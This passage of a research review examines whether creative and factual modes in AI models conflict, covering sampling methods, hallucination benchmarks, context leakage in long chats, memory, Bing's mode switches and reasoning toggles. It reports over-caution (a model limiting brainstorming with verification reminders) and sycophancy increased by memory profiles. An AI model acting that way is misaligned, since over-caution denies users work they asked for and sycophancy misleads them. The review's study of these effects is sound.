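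This shows that asking for varied answers need not make the best one worse, but not that readers can trust all of them. Each question has only one right answer, so five different answers include at least four wrong ones. The researchers also reported only how often models were right, without separating wrong answers from abstentions. A prompt that made a model attempt more questions could therefore increase both its right answers and its wrong ones, including fabrications.

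Another of their tests did show a small increase in invalid answers. It used 40 questions with at least 20 valid answers each, such as the one about US states. With ordinary prompting, models almost never gave an invalid answer but covered only 10 percent of the valid ones. With Verbalized Sampling, they covered 67 percent, and about 4 percent of their answers were invalid. The plain list had the same error rate, so the errors probably come from giving less obvious answers and not from stating probabilities. A novelist who asks for twenty Victorian remedies should therefore expect an occasional wrong one, whichever mode she uses.

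None of these tests included a factual question after a piece of fiction. They show that a writer can get variety without a setting that lowers accuracy in general, but they can't rule out that the resulting story would leak into a later answer about laudanum.

### Whether reducing hallucination dulls the writing

The trade-off can also run the other way, with measures against false answers making fiction less inventive. Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, expected this. They tested three methods that other researchers had designed to reduce hallucination:

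- Chain of Verification has the model draft an answer, write questions that check the draft, answer them and then revise.
- DoLa, short for Decoding by Contrasting Layers, compares the predictions of a model's final layer with those of an earlier one and favors tokens that gained support in between.
- Retrieval-augmented generation finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt.

They applied these to open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on two kinds of task. One was programming under a growing list of restrictions, where the creativity score was the share of a solution's techniques that appeared in none of about 30 human solutions. The other was story writing under 7 to 39 constraints, where the score reflected how rarely a story repeated short sequences of words. They used retrieval only for programming.

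Chain of Verification increased the story score by about 5 to 8 percent in two Llama models and about 2 percent in Mistral 7B. It increased the programming score by as much as 12.5 percent in the smallest Llama, but produced no clear gain in Mistral. DoLa lowered the story score by 2 to 8 percent and mostly lowered the programming score by less than 3 percent. Retrieval had no consistent effect, perhaps because the documents were coding tutorials mostly unrelated to the puzzles. None of the methods changed the scores much for correct programs or for coherent stories that met their constraints.

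Banerjee and colleagues relied on earlier work to show that the methods reduce hallucination and didn't measure it themselves, so they can't compare each method's gain in accuracy with its effect on creativity. Their creativity scores are also crude. The programming score counts an unusual technique even if the program fails. The story score tends to favor shorter texts, which have less room for repetition, so a revision step that merely trimmed the stories could look like it added creativity.

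DoLa changes the model's internal predictions as it writes, while checking a draft afterward leaves the model's way of writing alone. Banerjee and colleagues found that early layers, which DoLa subtracts, were the best predictors of creative output. When they strengthened the five layers most linked to creativity and weakened the five least linked, two models used more unusual programming techniques without writing fewer correct programs. This is compatible with Glazer and colleagues' finding that creativity and false answers overlap inside the model, since an internal intervention may disturb both. If the novelist wants the hospital records in her chapter checked, a separate checking step is therefore less likely to flatten her prose than a change to how the model generates text.

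### Answers that must be both new and true

Some requests belong to both modes. A historical novelist may want a surprising connection between two real people in 1870s London, but a false one is useless to her. CREATE, a benchmark by Wadhwa, Singha Roy and colleagues (2026), tests how well models find this kind of connection. One of its 931 questions is how the racing driver Sebastian Vettel is connected to someone who has been a partner of Kelly Piquet. One answer is that Vettel and Max Verstappen both drove for the team Toro Rosso, and Verstappen is Piquet's partner. Models list as many such connections as they can.

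The benchmark scores a list by its "creative utility". Each path gets 1 to 5 points for its weakest link, with more points for more exclusive links, so a shared stepfather is worth more than a shared nationality. The *i*-th path then adds

*λ*^(*i*−1) × points × distance from the most similar earlier path

where the distance is between 0 and 1, and *λ*, called patience, sets how much later paths count. A path with any false link gets nothing. Suppose that *λ* is 0.9 and a model gives two paths, one worth 4 points and another worth 3 at a distance of 0.5. The total is 4 + 0.9 × 3 × 0.5 = 5.35. If the first path turns out to be false, only the second counts, and the total drops to 3.

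Wadhwa and colleagues describe a trade-off in which creative utility falls as they raise the share of links in a path that must be true. The formula guarantees the fall, because removing paths from a list can never increase its score, but the size of the fall differs by model. At a patience of 0.9, requiring every link to be true lowered the score of Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 19.3 to 13.4 (31 percent), Gemini 3 Pro from 18.7 to 10.4 (44 percent), and the open model gpt-oss-120b from 16.9 to 9.1 (47 percent). Much of the creative utility of an unchecked list therefore comes from paths with invented links.

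The true losses are probably smaller, because the model that checked the links was too strict about obscure facts. Among 346 links that a researcher had looked up, it caught 94 percent of the false ones, but nearly half of the links it rejected were true. It rejected one link because it found no record of Rick McPhail, a real musician. The benchmark is meant to reward such obscure but true connections.

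Comparing models can't show whether a creative setting makes any one of them less accurate, but testing different prompts comes closer. The table gives creative utility at a patience of 0.9, counting only true paths, and the average number of true paths per question.

| Prompt | GPT-4.1: utility | GPT-4.1: true paths | GPT-5 mini: utility | GPT-5 mini: true paths | Claude Haiku 4.5: utility | Claude Haiku 4.5: true paths |
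|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.4 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 7.9 | 5.3 | 2.8 |
| "Be creative" added | 9.9 | 6.2 | 8.6 | 8.2 | 5.3 | 2.8 |
| Verbalized Sampling | 6.3 | 3.0 | 7.5 | 5.7 | 4.7 | 2.3 |
| Standard, then a request for more | 13.8 | 11.3 | 14.2 | 16.4 | 9.8 | 9.4 |

Telling the models to be creative didn't reduce the number of true paths, but it added little creativity, so a "creative mode" made of such an instruction might make no difference. Verbalized Sampling did worse than the standard prompt, which already asked for many different paths. The models gave fewer paths when they also had to assign probabilities. This fits the earlier comparison with plain lists, in which asking for several responses accounted for much of the benefit. Of these four prompts, the request for more answers worked best. For GPT-4.1, running the standard prompt several times and pooling the answers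 did better still, with a utility of 16.0. Both methods require more computing, but neither needs a special setting.

Wadhwa and colleagues attribute Gemini 3.1 Pro's poor score partly to its tendency to avoid answers that might be false. On a question about the basketball player Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, Claude Haiku 4.5 repeatedly wrote reminders to keep to what it could verify and then offered only six paths, while GPT-5 listed nineteen. This supports keeping strict factual instructions out of brainstorming. But the novelist looking for real connections still needs them to be true, so she would do better to brainstorm first and check each result afterward.

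### Whether one configuration can serve both aims

Mohsin and colleagues draw a much stronger conclusion, that "no single model configuration is optimal for all tasks". They write *A* for a model's accuracy, *C* for its creativity, *w* for the weight given to creativity and *K* for the model's total capacity, and propose that

*A* + *wC* = *K*

If *K* is fixed in *A* + *wC* = *K*, any gain in creativity (*C*) must reduce accuracy (*A*) by *w* times as much. The algebra is correct, but the equation assumes this tradeoff and isn't derived from how models work. At most, one might expect *A* + *wC* ≤ *K*, which allows both to improve together if a model is below the limit. Both did improve on average in Zhang and colleagues' tests, where Verbalized Sampling with reasoning more than doubled the diversity of poems and raised accuracy on SimpleQA by about 4 points.

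The equation also treats accuracy and creativity as competing within each answer, although people usually want them in answers to different requests. A model might give "Paris" a probability of 99 percent when asked for the capital of France, and each of four good story openings a probability of 25 percent when asked to begin a story. At a temperature of 1, it would be accurate on the first request and varied on the second without any change of settings. Mohsin and colleagues concede that diverse sampling does not reduce correctness where many continuations are valid.

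They add a second argument, based on work by others, that improvisation requires hallucination. A model that produced only text from its training data would never hallucinate, they argue, but it would never produce anything new. The claim that it would never hallucinate conflicts with their own account of training data. They put the share of demonstrably false claims in common web collections at 2 to 3 percent, and the model could repeat those claims. New text does have to go beyond the training data, but it can still be true, as a fresh explanation of why Victorian doctors prescribed laudanum can be.

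A narrower version of the claim still holds. A model may spread its probabilities because many answers are good or because it doesn't know the right one. Temperature has the same effect on four possible story openings at 25 percent each as on four possible doses at 25 percent each, though variety is welcome in openings and dangerous in doses. Declaring a mode would distinguish the two cases, but the request usually does so already, since "write the next scene" and "what is the maximum dose?" are easy to tell apart. A declaration adds most when the wording is ambiguous, as in the novelist's question about what is safe today.

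## Experiments on long chats, fresh sessions and memory

The novelist can remove the ambiguity in her question by writing "The story is over. What dose is safe by present-day standards?" But the forty exchanges with the physician would still be in the chat. She could instead ask in a new chat, which would contain nothing about her book.

### What the model has in front of it

In an ordinary chat, the mode is recorded only in the transcript that the model continues. A declaration of factual mode is one more line there, after everything the physician has already said.

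*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) offers a compact notation for this. Write *p*(*y*|*x*, ∅) for the probability that a model gives answer *y* to question *x* with nothing before it, and *p*(*y*|*x*, *c*) for the probability after accumulated context *c*. The difference between them is the effect of the context. If *m* is a declaration of factual mode and *u* is whatever the product has stored about the user, the novelist has three options:

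- same chat, after a declaration: *p*(*y*|*x*, *c*, *m*)
- new chat with memory on: *p*(*y*|*x*, *u*)
- new chat with memory off: *p*(*y*|*x*, ∅)

Saved memories, summaries of past chats and custom instructions all belong to *u*, and any of them can bring the physician back.

No published experiment appears to have compared these options after a piece of fiction. The closest is the chakra role-play in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, where an empty context serves as the new chat. The paper also includes a conversation about the model's own consciousness. Gemma's accuracy on that topic fell from 86 percent in an empty context to 36 percent after the conversation, a smaller drop than on chakras.

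The researchers didn't tell Gemma to return to facts before asking these questions. Adding an exchange in which it criticized its own claims was the closest they came to doing so, and even then its internal signals did not rank true answers about chakras above false ones.

### Whether a declared mode lasts

If the novelist declares her creative and factual modes at the start of a chat, the assistant has to keep following that instruction as the chat gets longer. In an early study of this problem, *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had pairs of chatbots with system prompts talk to each other. LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5 drifted from their prompts within eight rounds.

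Li and colleagues attribute this partly to attention decay. A model's attention to earlier tokens adds up to a fixed total, so an instruction's share tends to shrink as the chat grows. If attention were spread evenly, a 200-token instruction would get 10 percent of the total in a 2,000-token chat and 1 percent in a 20,000-token chat. Real attention is uneven, so these numbers are only illustrative.

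In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) studied seven newer models in conversations of over 100 rounds. They assigned each model fictional characters, such as the vampire Lestat, and asked it test questions at ten points in each conversation. As the conversations went on, the answers became more like those of a model with no assigned character. This happened faster when the user wanted practical help, such as recipes and travel plans, than when the user interviewed the character. The conversations fit easily within the models' limits on text length, so the models could still read the character description.

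The physician may therefore fade if the novelist keeps asking practical questions, but a standing rule to answer medical questions factually may fade too. Characters also don't always fade. In *ANIMASK* (2026), six models played characters in simulated story worlds, and their average scores for knowledge, relationships and traits stayed between 87 and 96 out of 100 and didn't typically decline. Perhaps the characters lasted because they never had to leave the story. If so, the physician is unlikely to fade during forty exchanges of uninterrupted fiction before the dose question.

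### What a final restatement recovers

Lu and colleagues found that a model's position relative to its default persona depends mostly on the latest message, which suggests that one clear request might be enough. But Laban and Hayashi (2025) found in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* that the earlier conversation can still interfere with the answer in tasks such as programming and arithmetic.

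Researchers split each task's instructions into pieces, which a simulated user revealed over several messages. In one example, the user asks how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs and only later mentions that the boy makes 20 an hour and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. Across 15 models, performance was 39 percent lower on average than when the model received the whole instruction at once. Models tended to guess the missing details, answer too early and then build on that answer.

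Two variations resemble the novelist's choice. In one, the user restated all the pieces in one final message. In the other, the user gave them all together at the start of a new chat. The table shows average scores out of 100 on four tasks.

| Model | Piece by piece | Restated in the same chat | All pieces in a new chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 50.4 | 66.5 | 84.4 |
| GPT-4o | 59.1 | 76.6 | 90.9 |

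The restatement recovered about half of the loss. Since the final message contained everything the model needed, the remaining gap of 14 to 18 points presumably came from the earlier turns. Laban and Hayashi advise users whose chat has gone wrong to put all their requirements into one message and send it in a new chat.

This is good evidence for starting a new chat when a task has built up over several messages, but the dose question may not be such a task. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini showed no loss in performance when the researchers divided a translation into parts that the model could complete one at a time. The dose question can also be answered on its own, unless the novelist has mentioned the patient's age in one message and a liver complaint in another.

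Later studies confirm the problem but disagree about its cause and size. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) reports that even frontier models still do worse over several turns, but that training brought models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to 92 to 100 percent of their single-message performance. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that models do worse because they misread what the user wants, not because they have lost any ability. If this is right, explicitly declaring the mode should help, because it states what the user wants.

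GPT-5's results depend on the task. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, its score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next, though follow-up questions may be harder. It was far steadier in *MIRAGE* (2026), which tests whether assistants can use evidence from earlier in a long conversation. It handled 76 of 100 items correctly at all three stages, while open models deteriorated more.

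*HalluHard* (2026) found that on tasks that required citations, hallucinations became more frequent as conversations went on and the same false references often reappeared, a pattern closer to leakage. An invented treatise that the physician cites early in the story might likewise return when the novelist asks for a real source. In coding conversations, hallucinations became less frequent, probably because later questions were narrower.

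### Asking the model to disregard the earlier chat

Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, tested requests much like the one the novelist would make. A simulated user argued for a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question with growing insistence, then withdrew the claim or asked the model to ignore it. The test covered seven open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and two sets of 500 questions, which makes 14 pairs of model and question set. The main measure is

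Δ = *p*(*w*|after the reset) − *p*(*w*|clean chat)

where *w* is the wrong answer the user had argued for. A pair counted as recovered if Δ was no more than 0.025 from zero and four other measures, including accuracy, were also close to their clean-chat values.

| What followed the pressure | Pairs recovered, of 14 |
|---|---|
| Request to ignore it and answer factually | 2 |
| User's admission of being wrong | 2 |
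| Warning in a system message | 2 |
| Request that the model check its answer | 3 |
| Neutral summary in place of the chat | 11 |
| Reconstruction of the task's facts in place of the chat | 12 |
| New chat | 14 |

The new chat's perfect score is close to guaranteed, since it is nearly the same as the clean chat used for comparison. The strict threshold also counts partial successes as failures. On a test of common misconceptions, for example, a request to start over reduced Qwen2.5-14B's probability for the wrong answer from 93 to 11 percent, compared with 8 percent in a clean chat. The same request was much less effective for Mistral-7B on a harder test, where it reduced the probability only from 92 to 75 percent, compared with 9 percent in a clean chat.

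The novelist also hasn't argued that the Victorian dose is correct. In Shnaidman's control conversations, where the false answer appeared but no user pressed for it, the average Δ was between 0.05 and 0.17, compared with 0.30 under pressure. Fiction may therefore have a weaker effect than persuasion, though the controls were not role-play.

Larger models may not need a new chat as much. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, had a simulated user talk models out of correct answers, then asked the questions again. Llama 3.2 3B was right 8 percent of the time in the same chat and 89 percent in a new one. Differences in wording could explain part of that gap, but with identical wording the model still got 16 of 46 right in the same chat and 41 in a new one. Six larger models, including GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen 3.8 27B, gained nothing from a new chat. In the 87 cases where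 they had accepted the false answer, they later got 79 right in the same chat and 75 in a new one.

Another experiment by Dutta and colleagues suggests that labels help. They edited 167 conversations so that the false claim appeared either as a plain assertion or as a quotation marked as unverified. Models repeated the false answer in 70 cases after the assertion and in 13 after the marked quotation. By analogy, the novelist might reduce leakage by marking the physician's medical claims as fiction while she writes, instead of relying on one declaration at the end.

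A new chat also removes useful information. Dutta and colleagues tried a policy that responded to any reversal by asking the question again in new chats. This eliminated the 2 false answers that had persisted in 200 cases. But in a separate set of 200 cases where the user's correction was genuine, the number of right answers fell from 163 to zero because the new chats did not contain the correction.

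*CHARM* (2026), which tested role-playing models, also found that earlier context can help. When GPT-4o played characters, it correctly handled only 10.4 percent of questions that crossed from one fictional universe into another, but 80.6 percent when it had first answered a related question about the character's limits in the same chat. Its earlier "no" seems to have influenced its later answer, just as an earlier mistake might.

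Results from other tasks are mixed. In *Escalate on Failure* (2026), one model attempted programming exercises in a fast mode, then retried those it failed in a reasoning mode. When it retried them in a new conversation, it solved 21 of 24 and 17 of 23 in two runs. When it continued the old conversation, it solved 15 of 24, 16 of 26 and 16 of 24 in three runs. In *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (2026), groups of AI agents received misleading information and then a correction. They made 57 of 120 decisions correctly with new contexts and 62 of 120 with the old dialogue. Neither difference is large enough to establish whether starting fresh helps.

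### When memory brings the old chat back

Many assistants now store information about users and add it to new chats, often by default. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Misleads*, tested how this affects factual answers. Their benchmark, PFQABench, combines the chat histories of 500 users with 1,000 questions. Half the questions require the history, and half are factual questions whose answers aren't in it. The researchers chose factual questions that resembled each user's past chats, to make confusion more likely. A novelist who asks about laudanum after months of discussing Victorian medicine is in a similar position.

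The researchers tested three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and four ways of supplying the history, as retrieved extracts or as summaries. Factual accuracy was only 9 to 40 percent. However, the published prompts tell the model to answer from the history or summary. A model that obeyed might reply that the history doesn't contain the answer, which would count as wrong, so the scores probably exaggerate the harm from memory in an ordinary product. Accuracy also fell as the researchers supplied more of the history, which is stronger evidence of harm.

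Sun and colleagues also had small models play students who learned facts from larger ones. Students whose teacher had access to a user's history gave an average of 10.5 percent fewer correct answers. This comparison has a similar flaw, because the researchers prompted that teacher to answer concisely from the history and the ordinary teacher to explain in detail, step by step.

Their proposed correction, Factuality-Preserving Personalized Steering, acts inside the model. It works at one layer, chosen because the history strongly affects the model's predictions there. A small classifier estimates the probability *q* that the history is distorting a factual answer. Let *h* be the model's internal state with the history, *v* the change the history made to it, and *s* a direction pointing from personal answers toward factual ones. The best overall version replaces *h* with

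*h* − *v*, if *q* ≥ *τ*

*h* + *γ*(*q* − 0.5)*s*, if *q* < *τ*

where *τ* is a threshold and *γ* sets the strength of the steering. The table shows the results when the history came as retrieved extracts.

| Model | Factual: before | Factual: corrected | Personal: before | Personal: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.8% | 80.4% | 35.6% | 34.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.4% | 79.2% | 35.6% | 33.6% |
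| Qwen2.5-14B | 30.0% | 80.0% | 38.8% | 36.0% |

Because *v* is the difference the history made, *h* − *v* is the state the model would have had without it. Above the threshold, the correction is much like turning memory off automatically, which a user can do by hand if the product allows it. The classifier's task may also have been easy, since the personal and factual questions came from different datasets and it could have learned to tell the datasets apart. It might do poorly on a question that needs both a detail of the novelist's plot and a real medical fact.

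Stored information can also make a model too agreeable. Jain and Park (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. Memory profiles were associated with the largest increases in overly affirmative replies, including a 45 percent rise for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the novelist's question assumes that the Victorian dose is safe, a model that has a stored profile of her might be less likely to object.

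Memory can also lose a statement's original context. In *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), two memory tools, mem0 and LangMem, recorded a colleague's reported promotion as settled fact. They recorded its reversal only if the correction came in the same session. Nobody seems to have tested this with fiction, but a tool that treated fiction the same way could save the physician's hospital as a real institution. The novelist would be wise to say that the hospital is invented before she closes the chat, and to check what the product has saved.

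### How the three boundaries compare

A new chat with memory off is the strongest protection against leakage, because nothing from the story can influence the answer. For some larger models, though, it may be no better than a clear instruction in the old chat.

The old chat and a new chat with memory on are harder to rank. The new chat usually contains much less of the story, perhaps a few sentences about the user and some extracts. But those fragments may no longer show that they came from fiction, and the novelist may not know they are there. In the old chat, the physician's lines at least appear beside the novelist's request for a story. The new chat is probably safer if the memory holds only her name and preferred spelling, and possibly worse if it holds "trained at" followed by the name of an invented hospital. Custom instructions also carry over, which helps if she has used them to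 tell the model to treat every question as factual unless she asks for fiction.

The novelist can ask the dose question in a new chat with memory off without losing anything. To ask whether her plot is medically plausible, she needs to share some of the book, so she could paste in a short summary that labels every invented detail. Shnaidman's results with neutral summaries suggest that this would avoid most of the old chat's influence.

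## What deployed mode switches change

So far the novelist has had to keep fiction and fact apart herself, by wording a request carefully or opening a new chat. A product could do this for her with a switch. Whether that helps depends on what the switch changes in the software, but users usually see only its label.

### Bing's creative, balanced and precise settings

The best-known switch between creative and factual answers was in Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which launched in February 2023. By March 1, 90 percent of users could choose among three settings, according to TechRadar (2023). PC Gamer's *One of Bing's new ChatGPT personalities wrote me some seriously puggy fanfic* quotes the descriptions shown at the start of a chat. Microsoft described "More Creative" responses as "original and imaginative" and "More Precise" responses as "factual and concise". It described the default, "More Balanced",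 as offering some of each.

On its blog, Microsoft described the same settings as chat "tones". Precise gave shorter answers that focused more on search, and Creative gave longer, more descriptive ones. This differs from a promise of accuracy, because a short answer taken from a search result can still be false.

Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, said in a post reproduced by OnMSFT (2023) that the settings used different prompts and models that Microsoft had trained differently. He also called Precise "much more factual", without giving figures. In August, The Decoder's *Bing Chat offers 100% GPT-4 in creative and precision modes* (2023) quoted him as saying that Creative and Precise ran entirely on GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, while Balanced used a mixture of models. If Precise did make fewer errors than Balanced, the stronger model could have been the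 reason, and Creative used that model too.

Microsoft also kept changing the settings without changing their names. TechRadar's *Microsoft’s ChatGPT-powered Bing gets a personality makeover you may not like* (2023) describes a March test that made Balanced quicker and its answers shorter. TechRadar's *Some users will find Microsoft’s Bing AI chatbot is suddenly a lot* (2023) reported that Microsoft finished a large update to Precise in September that added no features, "just better answers". Anyone who had compared the settings in spring would have had to compare them again in autumn.

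The settings didn't always behave as their names suggested. For Gizmodo's *‘Dance, Bing, Dance’*, a reporter asked for an essay on Lincoln's Gettysburg Address. Creative explained how one might write such an essay, while Precise wrote a short one. Asked for an opinion on bears, Precise said it had no opinions and listed some facts. Creative called bears fascinating, listed more facts and added some about the Chicago Bears football team. A handful of prompts is weak evidence, but the reporter thought the switch mainly changed the length of the answers and whether Bing pretended to have opinions.

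The early switch would also not have had to handle a long role-play, because Microsoft limited each conversation to six turns at the time. The novelist's physician role-play would have ended long before the fortieth exchange, whichever setting she chose.

### The same questions in all three settings

Only one published study appears to have tested all three settings with the same questions. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Accuracy of an AI-Powered Search Engine*, Liu, Okuhara and colleagues (2025) asked Bing in Japanese whether each of 30 dietary supplements was effective against each of six conditions, including cancer, constipation and high blood pressure. They asked each of the 180 questions once per setting, between July and September 2023. Two physicians classified each answer by whether it described the supplement as effective, ineffective or of uncertain effectiveness, and the researchers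 compared these classifications with the physicians' own assessment of the scientific evidence.

| Setting | "Effective" | "Uncertain" | "Ineffective" | Agreed with the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative | 53 | 85 | 42 | 65 (36.1%) |
| Balanced | 86 | 54 | 40 | 57 (31.7%) |
| Precise | 81 | 55 | 44 | 57 (31.7%) |

Picking one of the three verdicts at random would agree with the evidence a third of the time, so none of the settings did noticeably better than chance. The differences in accuracy between the settings could also be due to chance. A rough calculation that treats the answers as independent gives a range from a 14-point advantage for Creative to a 5-point advantage for Precise. Precise could therefore be slightly more accurate on such questions, but not "much more factual".

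For someone deciding whether to buy a supplement, the first column matters more than the last. On these questions, Precise gave more false reassurance than Creative, even though Precise was the mode presented as factual. The physicians judged only 3 of the 180 combinations effective, one of them turmeric for joint pain, so at least 78 of Precise's 81 endorsements were unfounded. Creative made only 53 endorsements in all, because it more often called the evidence uncertain. The difference in endorsements is too large to be due to chance.

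Liu and colleagues suggest that Creative ran at a higher temperature, which let its reasoning depart from the dominant but incorrect claims on the web. They didn't measure the temperature, and Parakhin had mentioned other differences between the modes. A simpler explanation, which they also touch on, is that Precise stayed closer to its search results, whether or not those were right. Across all settings, 73 percent of the links led to pages they class as unverified, mostly blogs and personal articles about medicine. If many such pages recommend royal jelly for constipation, an answer that follows them will recommend it too.

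The test shows less about the settings than its design suggests. Liu and colleagues write that the three settings shared one model, but this conflicts with what Parakhin said about Balanced while they were collecting data. Microsoft's update to Precise may also have reached some users before data collection ended. Of the 540 answers, 54 cited a source that didn't support the claim, which is the error closest to fabrication, but the published figures don't divide these answers by setting.

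*The Use of Generative AI for Scientific Literature Searches for Systematic Reviews* tested Bing's Precise mode on its own. Asked 223 questions, Bing offered 48 studies. All 48 existed, since Bing linked to its sources, but it wrongly presented 27 of them as randomized trials.

*Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* reports that Precise tended not to commit to an option in a test of social judgment. This seems at odds with how readily it endorsed supplements. Perhaps Precise avoided firm answers when a question required its own judgment but gave them when a web page supplied an answer. If so, its caution would offer little protection against an unreliable web page.

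### A safeguard that most users left off

Even if a setting did reduce errors, it would protect only the people who chose it. Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Chat / Microsoft Copilot Mode Usage* (November 2023) quoted Parakhin's estimate that 60 to 70 percent of people used Balanced, the default and fastest mode. Creative and Precise each had about 15 percent.

When the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch confronted Microsoft with false answers that Bing had given about elections, a spokesperson said that the company had improved the system and corrected some of the answers, and that it offered an "Exact" mode for more precise ones. But the researchers had used Balanced mode, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft unable or unwilling to fix Bing Chat misinformation issues, says AlgorithmWatch*. AI Forensics' *Chatbots* (2024) gives the error rate in that investigation as 30 percent. All twelve answers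 to one question about Switzerland's largest parties listed the CVP instead of Die Mitte, and eight named another party that no longer existed.

Microsoft's reply left voters to find the safer setting themselves, and the test can't show whether that setting was safer. The mistakes about parties seem to come from outdated information. A better setting could have corrected them by using current sources, but a more factual tone would not have helped.

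Companies later began to block questions about elections automatically, a safeguard that requires no choice by the user. AI Forensics found that Google's Gemini did this with 98 percent consistency and Microsoft's Copilot with only 50 percent. The web version of ChatGPT had no additional restriction. Blocking a topic prevents true answers as well as false ones, so it suits a few sensitive subjects much better than everyday research for a novel.

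### From a choice of style to a choice of effort

Microsoft renamed Bing Chat as Copilot in late 2023, and the three settings disappeared over the following year. In May 2024, an anonymous user could find only the middle one, Balanced (Anonymous, 2024, *Why does Copilot's conversation style option leave only "more Balanced"?*). In July, another user complained of errors and wrong answers on a computer, where Precise was no longer available for programming questions (_DebNotFound_, 2024, *Disaapearance of More Precise and More Creative Options*).

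Another user in that discussion relayed an explanation from Microsoft's support staff that choosing a model placed a mental burden on users, so Microsoft wanted Copilot to choose for them. The same user advised naming the desired style in the prompt. A third user tried this without success, and a paying customer reported getting only creative answers. These are anecdotes, but they illustrate a drawback of automatic selection. When the software picks the wrong mode, users have no setting to correct it.

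Microsoft redesigned Copilot later in 2024, and Windows Central's *The new Copilot AI experience makes it difficult for Microsoft* (2024) reports complaints about the change. One user had lost both the choice of modes and the links from answers to sources. Given how Precise mode performed on supplements, losing the links probably mattered more for anyone checking facts.

Copilot still has modes, but they divide its work differently. Microsoft's help page listed five in May 2026. The last column is partly inference, since Microsoft doesn't describe the software in detail.

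| Mode | Microsoft's description | What it mainly alters |
|---|---|---|
| Quick response | Immediate, straightforward answers | Reasoning effort |
| Think Deeper | Up to 10 seconds for a more thoughtful answer | Model and reasoning effort |
| Smart | GPT-5 thinks deeply or quickly, depending on the task | Model and reasoning effort |
| Study and learn | Explains concepts and guides the user to an answer | Instructions |
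| Search | Current answers from the web, with citations | Sources |

None of these modes specifies whether the user wants fact or fiction. Microsoft recommends Smart for both "reliable insights" and "creative problem-solving", so the novelist could use it for the physician's dialogue and for the dose. She can easily switch modes before any prompt, but if she switches to Search mid-chat, the physician's lines are presumably still part of Copilot's input when she asks her question.

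A setting that changes only an assistant's personality or style has even less to do with facts. Where such a setting works through a system prompt, the closest evidence comes from Ibrahim and colleagues and from Shi and colleagues, who found that prompting for a warm manner made some models less accurate. A user who picks a friendly style for companionship therefore has some reason to turn it off before asking about medicine.

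### Switching reasoning on and off

A reasoning switch makes a model write out its thinking before it answers. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measures how this affects factual answers in Qwen3, a family of open models that can answer with or without this step. Both modes use the same model. In thinking mode, it first writes its reasoning in a marked block. In non-thinking mode, the prompt already contains an empty block, so the model goes straight to the answer. The switch therefore changes the text the model is given, as a declared factual mode would.

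The researchers asked models of five sizes the same TriviaQA questions in both modes. All figures in the table are percentages of all questions.

| Model size (parameters) | Right without thinking | Right with thinking | Wrong answers put right | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 24.7 | 31.6 | 12.3 | 5.4 |
| 4 billion | 39.8 | 46.1 | 12.2 | 5.8 |
| 8 billion | 52.2 | 56.4 | 11.7 | 7.5 |
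| 14 billion | 59.1 | 62.8 | 10.5 | 6.8 |
| 32 billion | 61.2 | 65.1 | 10.2 | 6.3 |

Thinking improved every model's score by about 4 to 7 points. But when it thought first, the 8-billion-parameter model missed about one in seven of the questions it had got right without thinking. For example, one model correctly said that Australia administers Christmas Island when it answered directly, but when it thought first, it confused the island with British territories and answered the United Kingdom. The reasoning in such cases often contained phrases like "But wait" and "Hmm, not sure".

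Wang and colleagues call this "thinking-induced hallucination". They argue that a model can work out the answer to a mathematics problem from the information in the question, but a factual question depends on something the model has to remember. If the model's memory is unreliable, more thinking adds associations but no evidence.

That is plausible, but the last column probably overstates the damage. The models chose their words partly at random in both modes, and the sampling temperature was 0.6 for thinking and 0.7 for direct answers. Some answers would have changed if a model had answered twice in the same mode. Without knowing how many, we can't tell how many of the losses were caused by thinking. The net gain is more certain because it appears at every model size.

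The gain was also small on obscure facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, thinking raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score only from 4.1 to 4.6 percent. The scoring did not separate wrong answers from abstentions, so these tests don't show whether thinking made the models more willing to admit ignorance. It may make some models less willing. In Artificial Analysis's results, Gemini 4 Carbon guessed more often at high effort than at medium effort, but that is one model, and the two results may come from different versions of the test.

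### Letting the software choose

The 8-billion-parameter model answered 63.9 percent of TriviaQA questions correctly in at least one mode, so it would have achieved that score if software could always choose the better mode. Part of the potential gain is due to luck in sampling, but a product like Copilot could hope to gain the rest by choosing a mode for the user.

Wang and colleagues built three selectors to try to capture it. The first was a separate classifier that decided from the question whether the model should think. The second trained the model to decide for itself from examples, and the third trained it to do so by trial and reward. On TriviaQA, the three scored 54.9, 52.4 and 56.1 percent, all below the 56.4 percent the model reached by thinking every time. Averaged over six sets of factual questions, the third selector matched constant thinking and the other two scored lower.

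These models were small, and the selectors in commercial products may be better, but the difficulty probably isn't limited to small models. A selector has to predict from the question alone how the model will perform on it, as did PRISM's gate, which decided when to apply a persona. Recognizing that a question is factual is easier, but it wouldn't show whether thinking will help.

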